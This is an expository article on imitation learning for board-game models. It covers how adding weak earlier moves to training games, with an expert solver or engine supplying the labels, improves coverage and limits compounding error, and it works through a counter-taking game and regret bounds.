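# Deliberately weak earlier moves in training data for game-playing imitation

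## Learning to play from expert records

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from examples of someone doing it well. In board games, the examples are usually records of strong players' games, and the model learns to choose the move the strong player made in each position. This simple method often works, but strong players seldom get into bad positions, so their records contain few examples of how to play one. A model trained only on them may play badly after it or its opponent makes a mistake. One remedy is to put weak or random moves into the games on purpose and have the model copy only the move that a strong player or program chooses afterwards.

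Imitation learning is decades old. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) list ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, among its early successes. ALVINN's neural network, which had a single hidden layer of five units, learned to steer a vehicle from camera images and later drove across North America. AlphaGo, which beat a human master at Go, also started from a network trained on human games.

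### Positions, policies and experts

A *position* is everything about the current situation that matters for the next move. General theory, which also covers robots and cars, calls this a *state*. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. The board is the whole position, since you can work out whose turn it is by counting the discs. A chess position includes more than the board. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) describes it with 75 entries. Sixty-four give the contents of the squares, and the other eleven cover the side to move, the remaining castling rights, any *en passant* capture (a pawn capture that is legal for one turn only) and two move counters.

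A *policy* is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, in every position. The probability that policy $\pi$ chooses move $a$ in position $s$ is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A neural network, a person, or a random-number generator that picks among the legal moves with equal chances can be a policy. The *expert* is the policy the model should copy, and it need not be human. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) treats the expert as an oracle that the learner can query for the right action in a state, with no access to how it decides.

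The *horizon*, written $T$, is the number of decisions in one game or task. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) sets it at 9 for tic-tac-toe and 42 for Connect Four, one decision for each cell of the board.

The last of the basic terms is the *state distribution*, which is how often each state occurs when a given policy plays. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it in two steps. They take the probability $d_\pi^t$ of each state at step $t$ if policy $\pi$ has made every decision up to then, and average over the whole task:

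$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$$

If a policy always opens Connect Four in the centre column, its state distribution gives probability zero to every later position where the bottom cell of that column is empty. In a two-player game, the distribution also depends on the opponent, because the same policy will meet different positions against a beginner than against a master.

### From a game record to training pairs

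A chess record might begin 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, which means that White moved a pawn to e4, Black answered with a pawn to e5, and then each side brought out a knight. The first training pair consists of the starting position and the move e4. The second consists of the position after e4 and Black's reply e5, and so on until the game ends. A record of 80 moves, counting each player's turn as one, yields 80 pairs, or about 40 if the designer keeps only the stronger player's moves. The move in each pair is the *label*, the answer the model should learn to produce.

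The pairs don't have to stay in order. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess, removed duplicate positions, and shuffled the remaining 530 million or so before training. The model is not told which positions came from the same game.

*Behavioural cloning* is supervised training of a policy to predict the move an expert made in each recorded position. Write the dataset as $M$ pairs $(s_j, a_j)$ of position and expert move, and let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training looks for

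$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

Training adjusts the model to raise the probabilities it gives to the expert's moves in the recorded positions. The penalty for each pair of position and expert move is the negative logarithm of the move's probability. It is zero if the probability is one, about 0.7 if it is one half, and about 4.6 if it is one in a hundred, so the model is penalized heavily when it gives the expert's move a very low probability.

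The sum covers only the recorded positions, so a position missing from the data adds no penalty, however badly the model would play it. Ross and colleagues make the same point in terms of distributions. Ordinary supervised training makes the loss small on the states the *expert* visits, but performance in use depends on the loss on the states the *learner* visits. The two losses can differ because one wrong move may lead to states where further mistakes are more likely.

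### The current board or the list of moves

Many game-playing models, especially those built like language models, predict the next move from the moves played so far instead of from the current position. Chess has a standard text format for each kind of input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes FEN as a compact code for a single position, with no history, and PGN as a record of the moves in order, which a reader must replay to find out where the pieces stand.

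A move-list model therefore has more to learn. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, describe what it learns as a composition of two functions, one from the move list to the board and one from the board to a good move. A board model needs only the second. In their experiments with two networks of equal size, the network given move lists matched the top choice of Stockfish, a leading chess program, about 40% of the time, and the one given boards did so just over 60% of the time. The gap suggests that the form of the input matters but does not establish it, because the two networks learned from different datasets, the board network could attend to its whole input at once while the other read from left to right, and each figure comes from a single training run.

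Reconstructing the board is hard enough to serve as a test by itself. Walker and Lyons built their benchmark of 10 million games around this task. The model receives the moves and must report all 75 entries after each one, and a single wrong entry counts as failure.

Board input also has a small gap, because FEN does not show whether a position has occurred before, and a chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by checking whether the model's next move would trigger the rule and, if so, scoring that move as a draw. Their model still could not plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition. The problem does not arise in Connect Four, where every move adds a disc and so no position can recur.

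The effect of weak *prior moves*, the moves played before a recorded position, depends on whether a model's input is a board or a move list. A board model can't distinguish between two games that reach the same position by different routes, so it can't react to whether the earlier moves were sensible. A move-list model sees those moves, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that weak moves in the history push such models towards weaker continuations.

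### Two decisions in every dataset

Whoever builds a training set chooses which positions to include and which move to record for each. These choices are separate, but that is easy to miss in a plain expert record, where the expert's earlier moves lead to each position and the expert's next move is the label.

The positions in a training set and their labels can easily come from different sources. The *behaviour policy* is the policy whose moves generate the positions, and the *labelling expert* is the player or program that supplies the labels. In the Lichess dataset of Ruoss and colleagues, the behaviour policy is a crowd of human players and the labelling expert is Stockfish, so the human's next move does not affect the label. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) separated the two further in its Connect Four work, which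 trained an image-generating model to draw the best move on a picture of the board. The positions came from partly random play, and the labels came from a program that plays perfectly.

This is the central idea of the remedy. Weak moves may choose the position. An expert still chooses the label.

When a model's input is the board position, bad moves in the data teach it bad play only if they are labels, the moves it is trained to copy. According to Junkin and Nathanson, a copying model can be no more skilled than whoever made those moves. The model never learns to repeat a blunder that only sets up the next position.

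### Exact solvers

The remedy needs an expert that can correctly label strange positions. For some games, this can be an *exact solver*, a program that works out the result of a position under perfect play by both sides and uses it to find the best move.

Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, shows how this can work for a whole game. His program first generates every position that legal play can reach, one move at a time from the empty board. Then it works backwards from finished games, whose results are known. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If no move wins but at least one leads to a draw, the position is a draw. Otherwise it is a loss. The program applies these rules move by move back to the empty board, which determines the result of every position. Connect Four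 has about 4.53 trillion positions, and the program handles them in large sets. It took 47 hours on one processor core to produce a table of 89.6 gigabytes.

A table of wins, draws and losses leaves many moves tied, because several moves may win. Böck added a search that finds the fastest win or the slowest loss. The widely used Connect Four solver by Pascal Pons also gives the exact distance to the end of the game, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains. A designer can use that distance to choose which of several winning moves becomes the label.

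A game can count as "solved" and still lack the labels this method needs. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, separates three levels that matter here:

- A *weak* solution gives the result from the starting position and a strategy that secures it against any replies. If that result is a draw, the strategy may miss a win that the opponent's blunder has made available and still qualify.
- A *semi-strong* solution gives best replies wherever one player has followed a fixed perfect policy and the other has played anything at all.
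- A *strong* solution gives the value and best play in every position that legal moves can reach.

A semi-strong solution can be enough for data in which only one side makes mistakes. For Connect Four, it covers about 9,000 times fewer positions than a strong solution. If both sides have played random moves, the semi-strong solution may well not cover the resulting position, so the designer needs a strong solution or a solver that can work out any position on request.

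### Game engines

Chess has far too many positions for a complete table, so designers use a *game engine*, a program that plays by searching ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions are. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) contrasts Stockfish, whose search skips lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move, with AlphaZero and its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero, whose networks learned by self-play.

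An engine's label is only a very good estimate, and its quality depends on how long the engine searches. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each legal move, or roughly a second and a half per position. With this setup, Stockfish earned a rating of 2713 against other programs on Lichess. It was rated 2940 when it spent about the same total time on the position as a whole, so the labels fell somewhat short of what the engine could do.

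The same study shows that an engine can provide more training data per position than a single move. Its best-known model, which played human opponents at grandmaster level without search, was trained to predict the engine's score for every legal move. In a smaller comparison, score prediction matched the engine's best move 63.0% of the time, against 56.7% for behavioural cloning. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to there being far more scores than best moves to train on.

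### Why labels are cheap in games

Scoring those 530 million positions took the equivalent of about 24 years on a single processor. Nobody had to score individual positions by hand, and the work can be split across as many machines as the designer can afford. For Connect Four, *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* used a solver that could be queried during training with almost no extra computation.

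Robotics usually has no such oracle, so a person has to show the robot what to do. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports that each demonstration given by remote control of a robot arm takes about 48 seconds of human time, including resetting the scene. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), the work takes two people and yields about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour. One demonstration contains many pairs of state and action, so these figures are not directly comparable with a figure per chess position. The total human time grows with every new demonstration, and Osa and colleagues observe that covering all situations this way is usually too expensive. Both projects try to reduce this time by generating demonstrations from human video. *Real2Sem2Real* produces 2,000 demonstrations from about a minute of human time and two and a half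 hours of computing.

Labeling unusual states is also harder when the expert is a person. Suppose a driver turns the wheel to show the right correction while a half-trained policy controls the car. The driver can't feel the car respond to the steering. People rely on that feedback to steer, and *HG-DAgger* (2018) argues that their labels get worse without it. Stockfish and a Connect Four solver don't need such feedback. The designer can set up any legal position in memory and request a move, and with a fixed time limit, an absurd position takes no longer to label than an ordinary one.

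## The positions that expert play leaves out

A solver or engine labels only the positions the designer gives it, and expert games supply a narrow selection. *Coverage* is the extent to which training data include the states the model will encounter in use. A *weak-play position* is one that arises only after at least one move the expert would not have made. Games between experts therefore contain no weak-play positions, although a model may encounter them in every game it plays.

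### A pile of 21 counters

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. You win by leaving your opponent a multiple of four. Whatever they take, you can then take enough to bring the total for the round to four, until you take the last counter. With $n$ counters in the pile, the winning move is therefore to take $n \bmod 4$, the remainder after dividing $n$ by four. If the remainder is zero, every move loses against correct replies.

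Suppose the expert takes $n \bmod 4$ whenever possible and takes one counter in a lost position. Taking one doesn't delay defeat, since each round removes four counters whatever the loser does.

Two such experts always play the same game. The first player takes one counter and leaves 20, the second takes one and leaves 19, and the first takes three and leaves 16. The last two moves then repeat until no counters are left. The winner moves at 21, 19, 15, 11, 7 and 3, and the loser moves at 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4. The other ten pile sizes (18, 17, 14, 13, 10, 9, 6, 5, 2 and 1) never occur.

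If the designer keeps only the winner's moves, the training set has six different pairs of position and move. The move is to take one at 21 and three at the other five positions. A learner can fit all six pairs with either the correct rule or "take three, except on the first move", and behavioural cloning gives both rules a penalty of zero.

The difference appears as soon as an opponent takes two counters from 20 and leaves 18. The right reply is to take two. The false rule gives three, which leaves 15, and a competent opponent wins from there. Taking three is wrong at all ten missing sizes, and illegal at 2 and 1. Adding the loser's moves to the data doesn't help, because the learner can then fit "take three from an odd pile and one from an even pile, except on the first move", which is also wrong at all ten.

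Now let the second player choose at random among the legal moves with probability 0.3 on each turn, and play as before the rest of the time. The first player is still the expert and still supplies the labels. From 20, the second player takes two counters with probability $0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.1$, so pile 18 follows in a tenth of games. Its label is two, and a single example of it rules out both false rules. The expert always restores a multiple of four, so the same thing can happen in every later round:

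| Second player faces | Expert faces next in 80% of games | Expert faces next in 10% of games each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 (take 3) | 18 (take 2), 17 (take 1) |
| 16 | 15 (take 3) | 14 (take 2), 13 (take 1) |
| 12 | 11 (take 3) | 10 (take 2), 9 (take 1) |
| 8 | 7 (take 3) | 6 (take 2), 5 (take 1) |
| 4 | 3 (take 3) | 2 (take 2), 1 (take 1) |

About a third of these games ($0.8^5$) still repeat the expert game move for move. The rest contain at least one of the missing sizes, and after 66 games there is at least a 99% chance that all ten have appeared.

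### Coverage as a ratio

The usual way to make coverage exact is to compare two distributions. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ in the process that generates the training data, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the state distribution of the policy in use. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$C_\pi = \max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

States that appear in neither distribution don't count. The coefficient is 1 if the data match what the policy meets, and it grows as the policy spends more time in states that are rare in the data. It is infinite if the policy can reach a state that the data never contain. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses this ratio between learner and expert, and *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines a version for state-action pairs.

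In the counter game, the expert record has an infinite coefficient for any model whose opponent sometimes takes two from 20. Suppose instead that the designer trains the model on games against the 30% random opponent, then has it play an opponent that always moves at random. If the model plays correctly, it will face pile 18 in a third of its games, compared with a tenth of the games in the data, so the coefficient is about 3.3.

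The same data can therefore have excellent coverage for one policy and no useful coverage for another. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that pure expert data score a perfect 1 for the expert's own policy. This suggests an argument for leaving expert records alone, since a model that copied the expert perfectly would meet only the expert's states. Spencer and colleagues similarly argue that plain behavioural cloning works when the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, because its error can fall to zero with enough data. In a two-player game, however, copying the expert perfectly prevents only the model's own mistakes, and the opponent can still take two from 20.

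Even when the coefficient is finite, weak coverage can increase the amount of data needed. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that one imitation algorithm can find a near-optimal policy from recorded data if the expert explores enough. The amount of data in the guarantee grows with the fourth power of a coefficient like the one above, so doubling the coefficient multiplies the amount by 16. This is an upper bound, and the algorithm may need much less in practice.

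### More games, and more varied games

More data improves coverage only if the process that generates it can produce the missing states. A million copies of the expert counter game contain the same six training pairs as one copy. Pile 18 never appears when two experts play each other, but against the 30% random opponent, the chance that it is still missing after $N$ games is $0.9^N$, which soon becomes negligible.

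*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) accounts for dataset size by considering how likely a state met in use is to lie near one in the data. By that measure, it finds that collecting more samples matters much more than reducing the randomness of the environment. Nearness is a sensible standard for steering a car, since similar views of the road usually call for similar steering. It can mislead in games, though, because the right move can differ even between positions as close as piles of 18 and 19.

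Making good games more varied, rather than just more numerous, is sometimes enough to supply the missing positions. In the counter game, an expert that varied its moves in lost positions would produce all ten missing pile sizes. Taking two from 20, for example, is no worse than taking one, so pile 18 counts as a weak-play position only if the expert has a fixed habit. In chess, however, master games can differ in opening, style and length and still hardly ever show what to do after a player gives away a queen for nothing. Adding more good games mostly adds more positions that good moves lead to.

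Counting the different states in a dataset can also be a misleading way to measure its coverage. *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020) used this measure for a simulated robot that handled a block, buttons, a drawer and a sliding door. It divided each measurement of these objects into ten ranges and counted how many combinations the data contained. The count did not reliably predict how well a policy trained on the data would perform. A dataset can include thousands of states that a game-playing model will never need and still lack states that come up in its games.

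### Repairs, punishments and decided results

What a gap in coverage costs depends on what good play could still achieve in the missing position.

A model can sometimes repair its mistakes. A Connect Four player may pass up a quick win and still have a slower one, and a car that drifts towards the edge of its lane can usually steer back. If the training data contain no states that follow such mistakes, a small slip may lose the game. Spencer and colleagues put this strongly, saying that a learner effectively cannot recover from an error that takes it to a state the demonstrator never visits. The counter game has no repairable mistakes, because each winning pile has exactly one winning move and any other move gives the opponent the win.

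In other positions, the opponent has made a mistake that the model can punish. Suppose the model plays second and its opponent opens by taking three from 21. An expert's opening would have left the model in a losing position, but now it faces 18 and can win by taking two. A model that has learned to take three puts the opponent back in a winning position.

Finally, some of the missing positions are already lost against an expert, such as a pile of 16. No move there beats an expert, so the designer needs some other basis for choosing a label. Missing coverage matters least in these positions, but it may still matter against a fallible opponent. For most pile sizes, an opponent that moves at random 30% of the time will miss the winning reply with probability 0.2, and the model can then exploit the mistake.

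These differences affect which player should make the random moves. In the games that produced the table above, only the second player moved at random, so the first player never had to play on after a mistake of its own and never faced a multiple of four. This does no harm in the counter game, because those positions are lost anyway. In chess or Connect Four, the same design would leave out most of the positions where the model has erred and can still recover, so the model's own side would have to make some of the weak moves.

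### Can a good learner fill the gaps?

One objection is that learners generalise, so a chess model that has understood the game should cope with a strange position as a person would, without having seen every position in training.

The counter game does not refute this. It proves that the expert record does not determine the rule, since a correct rule and a false one fit it equally well, but not that a large network would pick the false one. One could even argue that the network would pick the correct one, because $n \bmod 4$ fits all six of the winner's moves, while "take three" needs a special case for the opening. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) argues that without samples from every state, the learner is not guaranteed to fully acquire the expert's behaviour, but it also considers this requirement too strict to be the only test of a method.

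Evidence from Nim, a relative of the counter game with several piles, is mixed. *Impartial Games* (2022) found that neural networks have trouble learning Nim's winning rule, which depends on parity (whether certain counts are odd or even). Hiding even a small part of the position can leave no clue to who is winning, so a rough resemblance to a familiar position doesn't help. However, Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played Nim optimally, which shows that large pretrained models don't always adopt a false rule. But Nim's strategy is well known and probably appears often in their training text, so these models probably didn't have to work out the rule from a few expert moves.

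A small experiment by DeLeo and Guven (2022), in *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers*, comes closer to the counter game. They trained a language model on Nim games between a rule-based expert and a random player. Twenty games covered only about a tenth of the 1,331 possible positions, yet they report that the model learned to play like the expert. This is encouraging for generalisation, but the test opponent moved at random, so a partly wrong rule could beat it, and the training data already included positions from weak play because of the random player's moves.

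Chess provides much more evidence, and there it helps to consider whether a model's moves are legal separately from whether they are good. Models often still play legal moves in positions unlike those in their training data. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that a model trained on human games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time in randomly generated games. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports an error rate of only 0.02% for an Othello model whose training data left out a quarter of the game tree.

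Even models that almost always choose legal moves can make an illegal one over a whole game. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained move-list models on several collections of chess games. The models with large training sets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on held-out games. One of them, trained on 16 million human games, then played against an opponent that made random legal moves. After familiar openings, it made an illegal move in 11% of games. This rose to 24% when the game began with 20 random moves, and to 50% when it began with 60. Error rates per game are higher than rates per move. A model that made an illegal move once in every hundred moves would do so in about 40% of games in which it made 50 moves. The rise from 11% to 50% is still hard to explain if the model had simply learned the rules.

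The failures may also cluster around particular features of a position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on boards with randomly placed pieces. The side to move was in check on 54% of these boards, against 0.4% of the familiar ones. Positions in check accounted for between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves on the random boards. Errors are more likely in check anyway, because fewer moves are legal. Still, the result suggests that a designer may be able to improve coverage by adding positions with such features, without trying to sample every strange board.

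Good moves carry over to unfamiliar positions less reliably than legal ones. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* describes a model trained by behavioural cloning on Stockfish's labels, with some types of board, such as those with three white queens, removed from the training data. On boards with such extra pieces, the model chose a legal move 97% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, compared with 56% on ordinary test positions. On artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. On puzzles, however, the model did almost as well on the excluded types of board (68%) as on familiar ones (71%), perhaps because a puzzle usually has one clearly best move.

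Results from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game, also disagree. A small model by Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Chess960. The model in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* had nearly equal ratings in the two games on Lichess, but in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish it placed third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. This is probably because human opponents can't use their memorised openings in Chess960 either, so a model can play worse without its rating against them falling.

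Another problem with using these chess results to defend expert-only data is that both models learned from positions in ordinary Lichess games, which are full of human blunders. Their training data therefore already contained many positions reached through weak play. Before they faced any strange boards, they had trained on a much broader range of positions than a record of perfect play would have given them.

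*Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) includes a model trained only on games that Stockfish played against itself, which solved 2.2% of the test puzzles. A companion model trained on puzzle positions solved 81.7%, and adding the self-play positions to a mostly puzzle-based training set brought the score to 84.6%. The gap between the first two models is consistent with poor coverage, since Stockfish rarely makes the kind of mistake that a puzzle exploits. But the puzzle-trained model was also trained on the same type of problem as the test, and the choice of positions may not be the only cause of a score as low as 2.2%. A cleaner comparison would keep the labelling engine and the number of positions fixed, change only how the games reached those positions, and test both models in full games against opponents of different strengths.

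## How one mistake leads to others

In the counter game, an opponent's odd move produced the missing position. A model can also reach a missing position by making a wrong move. *Compounding error* is the growth in total error when one mistake leads to states where further mistakes are more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper bound on a cloned policy's *regret*, which is how much worse it performs than the expert. The bound grows with the square of the horizon $T$. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved that this quadratic growth disappears under certain conditions. A designer considering adding weak moves to a dataset needs to know which result applies, because the weak moves might address a problem the model doesn't have.

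### Where the square comes from

The argument has four premises:

1. In the states the expert visits, the model chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the $T$ decisions.
2. Nothing is known about how the model behaves in any other state.
3. Each decision costs between 0 and 1.
4. The model acts in the same environment that produced the expert's data.

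Suppose the expert always makes the same move in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the model's error rate at decision $t$, measured on the expert's states, so that $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T = T\varepsilon$. Until its first mistake, the model has made exactly the expert's moves, so it is still in a state the expert could have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at decision $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, nothing rules out the worst case, which is a cost of 1 for that decision and every later one, or $T-t+1$ in total. Writing $J$ for expected total cost, $\pi$ for the model and $\pi^*$ for the expert,

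$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities for a first mistake. The other counts the decisions that a first mistake can spoil.

With $T = 40$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 16 bad moves per game, even though the model is right 99% of the time. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, citing an example in which the cloned policy's cost is $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$. A model whose mistakes always start on the first move would have this cost. It would play all 40 moves badly in 40% of games, which averages 16 bad moves per game.

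A model whose mistakes are spread evenly does better. If it has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each decision and never recovers, the expected number of bad moves is

$$T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon)^t \approx 7.2$$

About two thirds of the model's games contain no mistakes, and the rest contain about 22 bad moves each. If the model instead recovers at once from every mistake, it makes an average of $T\varepsilon = 0.4$ bad moves per game.

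Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula from work by Kääriäinen on predicting sequences, where each prediction depends on the one before. It gives the same count as a process in which every slip switches the model from right to wrong or back again, so that the model recovers only when a second slip happens to cancel the first. This kind of luck helps very little:

| After a mistake, the model | Bad moves, $T=40$ | Bad moves, $T=80$ |
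|---|---|---|
| recovers at once | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| recovers only through a second slip | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| never recovers | 7.2 | 25.3 |
| reaches the upper bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ | 16 | 64 |

Doubling the length of the game doubles the first row and more than triples the next two. The bound stops being informative once $T\varepsilon$ reaches 1, because it then allows every move to be bad. At an error rate of 1%, this happens when the game is 100 decisions long.

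These are counts of bad moves, but most board games score only the result. A model that plays 22 bad moves in a row still loses only one game. If the total penalty for a game is at most 1, then 1 replaces $T-t+1$ in the sum above, and the bound falls to $T\varepsilon$. The quadratic bound therefore describes tasks where penalties add up from step to step, such as driving, better than it describes win rates. Win rates depend on how often a single bad move is enough to lose.

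### Recoverability

*Recoverability* is how cheaply an expert could repair a single wrong action if it took over immediately afterwards. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert finish the task. Ross and colleagues use a number $u$ that satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$$

for every action in every state the model can reach. For a car that can only drift in its lane, $u$ is small. For one that can go over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$.

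Their second theorem states that a policy's extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is its error rate on the states it visits itself. The proof considers games in which the model makes the first $t$ decisions and the expert makes the rest. At $t=0$ the expert plays the whole game, and at $t=T$ the model does. Raising $t$ by one changes a single decision, in a state that the model's own play has reached. The model differs from the expert there with some probability, and when it does, the difference adds at most $u$ to the cost. Adding up the $T$ changes gives the bound. With $T=40$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, the bound is 0.4 for $u=1$, 2 for $u=5$, and 16 again for $u=40$.

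The change from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon'$ matters because recoverability is a property of the task and the expert, and it doesn't guarantee that the model can recover. An expert may easily steer away from the kerb, while a model that has never trained on a view of the kerb drives into it. The number of bad moves falls from 7.2 to 0.4 only if a good continuation exists and the model has learned it. Expert labels in weak-play positions can help the model learn a good continuation, but they can't create one where none exists. The labels should therefore help most in games where mistakes are repairable and expert records seldom show the repair.

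Ross and colleagues show that $u$ stays small however long the task is if the expert, after a mistake, soon returns to roughly the states it would have been in anyway. For example, if the effect of a disturbance halves at every step, the total is about $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$ steps' worth of cost. Without this kind of recovery, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and even a low error rate on the model's own states gives no better guarantee than the original bound.

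For board games, $u$ is pessimistic because it describes the worst position. Chess and Connect Four both have positions where one move turns a win into a loss, so if only the result counts, $u$ takes its largest possible value in both. But a player can recover from many mistakes in these games, so how often the model reaches positions with only one good move probably matters more than the worst case.

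### The quadratic penalty can disappear

Foster, Block and Misra kept behavioural cloning as it was and changed the analysis. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate the main result for an expert that always makes the same move in a given state. After training on $n$ expert games, the model's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most about

$$\frac{R\,\log B}{n}$$

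where $R$ is the largest total score in one game and $B$ is the number of policies that the learner can choose from. If each decision can earn one point, then $R = T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$.

A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose that the learner has a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and that each candidate always makes the same move in a given position. The learner keeps any candidate that agrees with the expert on every move of 10,000 games. Consider a candidate that would disagree at least once in a fraction $p$ of expert games. It survives with probability $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is tiny too. Allowing for all million candidates, there is a 99% chance that every survivor has

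$$p \le \frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000 / 0.01)}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0018$$

This calculation does not depend on the length of the game, so a surviving policy deviates from the expert in fewer than one game in 500, whether the games last 40 moves or 400. Even if it never recovers from a deviation, it makes at most 0.07 bad moves per game on average when $T = 40$, and 0.74 when $T = 400$. If we knew only that the error rate *per move* was at most 0.0018, Ross and Bagnell's bound would be 2.9 bad moves per game when $T = 40$, and 295 when $T = 400$.

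The older theorem still holds and is tight for a given error rate per move. The newer analysis shows that training on whole expert games can control the chance $p$ of making any mistake in a game, which is more useful. For a given $p$, the error rate per move is high if the model usually errs on many moves of the same game, and low if its only mistake is on the first move. The older argument has to allow for the worst combination of the two.

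The same reasoning extends to policies that give probabilities when they are trained with logarithmic loss, the penalty described earlier for behavioural cloning. The logarithms of the individual move probabilities sum to the logarithm of their product, so the training objective compares policies by the probability they give to all of the expert's choices in a game. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the consequence in terms of *Hellinger distance*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared distance between the model's distribution over complete games and the expert's is at most $2\log(B/\delta)/n$, which does not contain $T$ either.

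The rates also depend on whether the expert's choices are random and on whether the model uses the same rule throughout the game. The table below omits constants. Its first two columns of rates assume one rule for the whole game, and the last assumes a separate rule for each decision, chosen from $B_1$ candidates. Separate rules allow $B_1^T$ possible policies, and since $\log B_1^T = T\log B_1$, the extra factor of $T$ returns.

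| Expert | One rule, game worth at most 1 | One rule, each decision worth at most 1 | Separate rules, each decision worth at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same move in a position | $\dfrac{\log B}{n}$ | $\dfrac{T\log B}{n}$ | $\dfrac{T^2\log B_1}{n}$ |
| Sometimes chooses differently | $\sqrt{\dfrac{\log B}{n}}$ | $T\sqrt{\dfrac{\log B}{n}}$ | $T\sqrt{\dfrac{T\log B_1}{n}}$ |

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives the two rates in the middle column. An ordinary chess network uses the same weights on every move, so it belongs in the first two columns. Randomness in the expert matters more in practice. Halving the bound takes twice as many games if the expert is consistent, like a solver with a fixed rule for breaking ties, but four times as many if the expert's choices vary, as they do with a crowd of human players.

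Foster, Block and Misra also tested the prediction in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, and in the Atari shooting game Beamrider. As the horizon grew, regret did not grow in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider. The theory predicts this when the range of total scores stays fixed. These results are good evidence that longer tasks need not be harder to clone, although both tasks involve a single learner in an environment that stays the same between training and testing.

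Besides logarithmic loss, the guarantee has other requirements. The model must be able to represent the expert's policy, training must find a policy that fits the data about as well as possible, and there must be enough independent expert games relative to the number of candidate policies. Real networks have infinitely many settings, but Rohatgi and colleagues note that standard arguments extend the result by treating nearly identical policies as one. The moves must also be discrete. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* reports that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, logarithmic loss cannot solve the problem of copying a deterministic expert, and errors in that setting can grow exponentially with the horizon. Board games avoid this difficulty because the model's move either matches the expert's or doesn't.

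### Paying for labels instead of games

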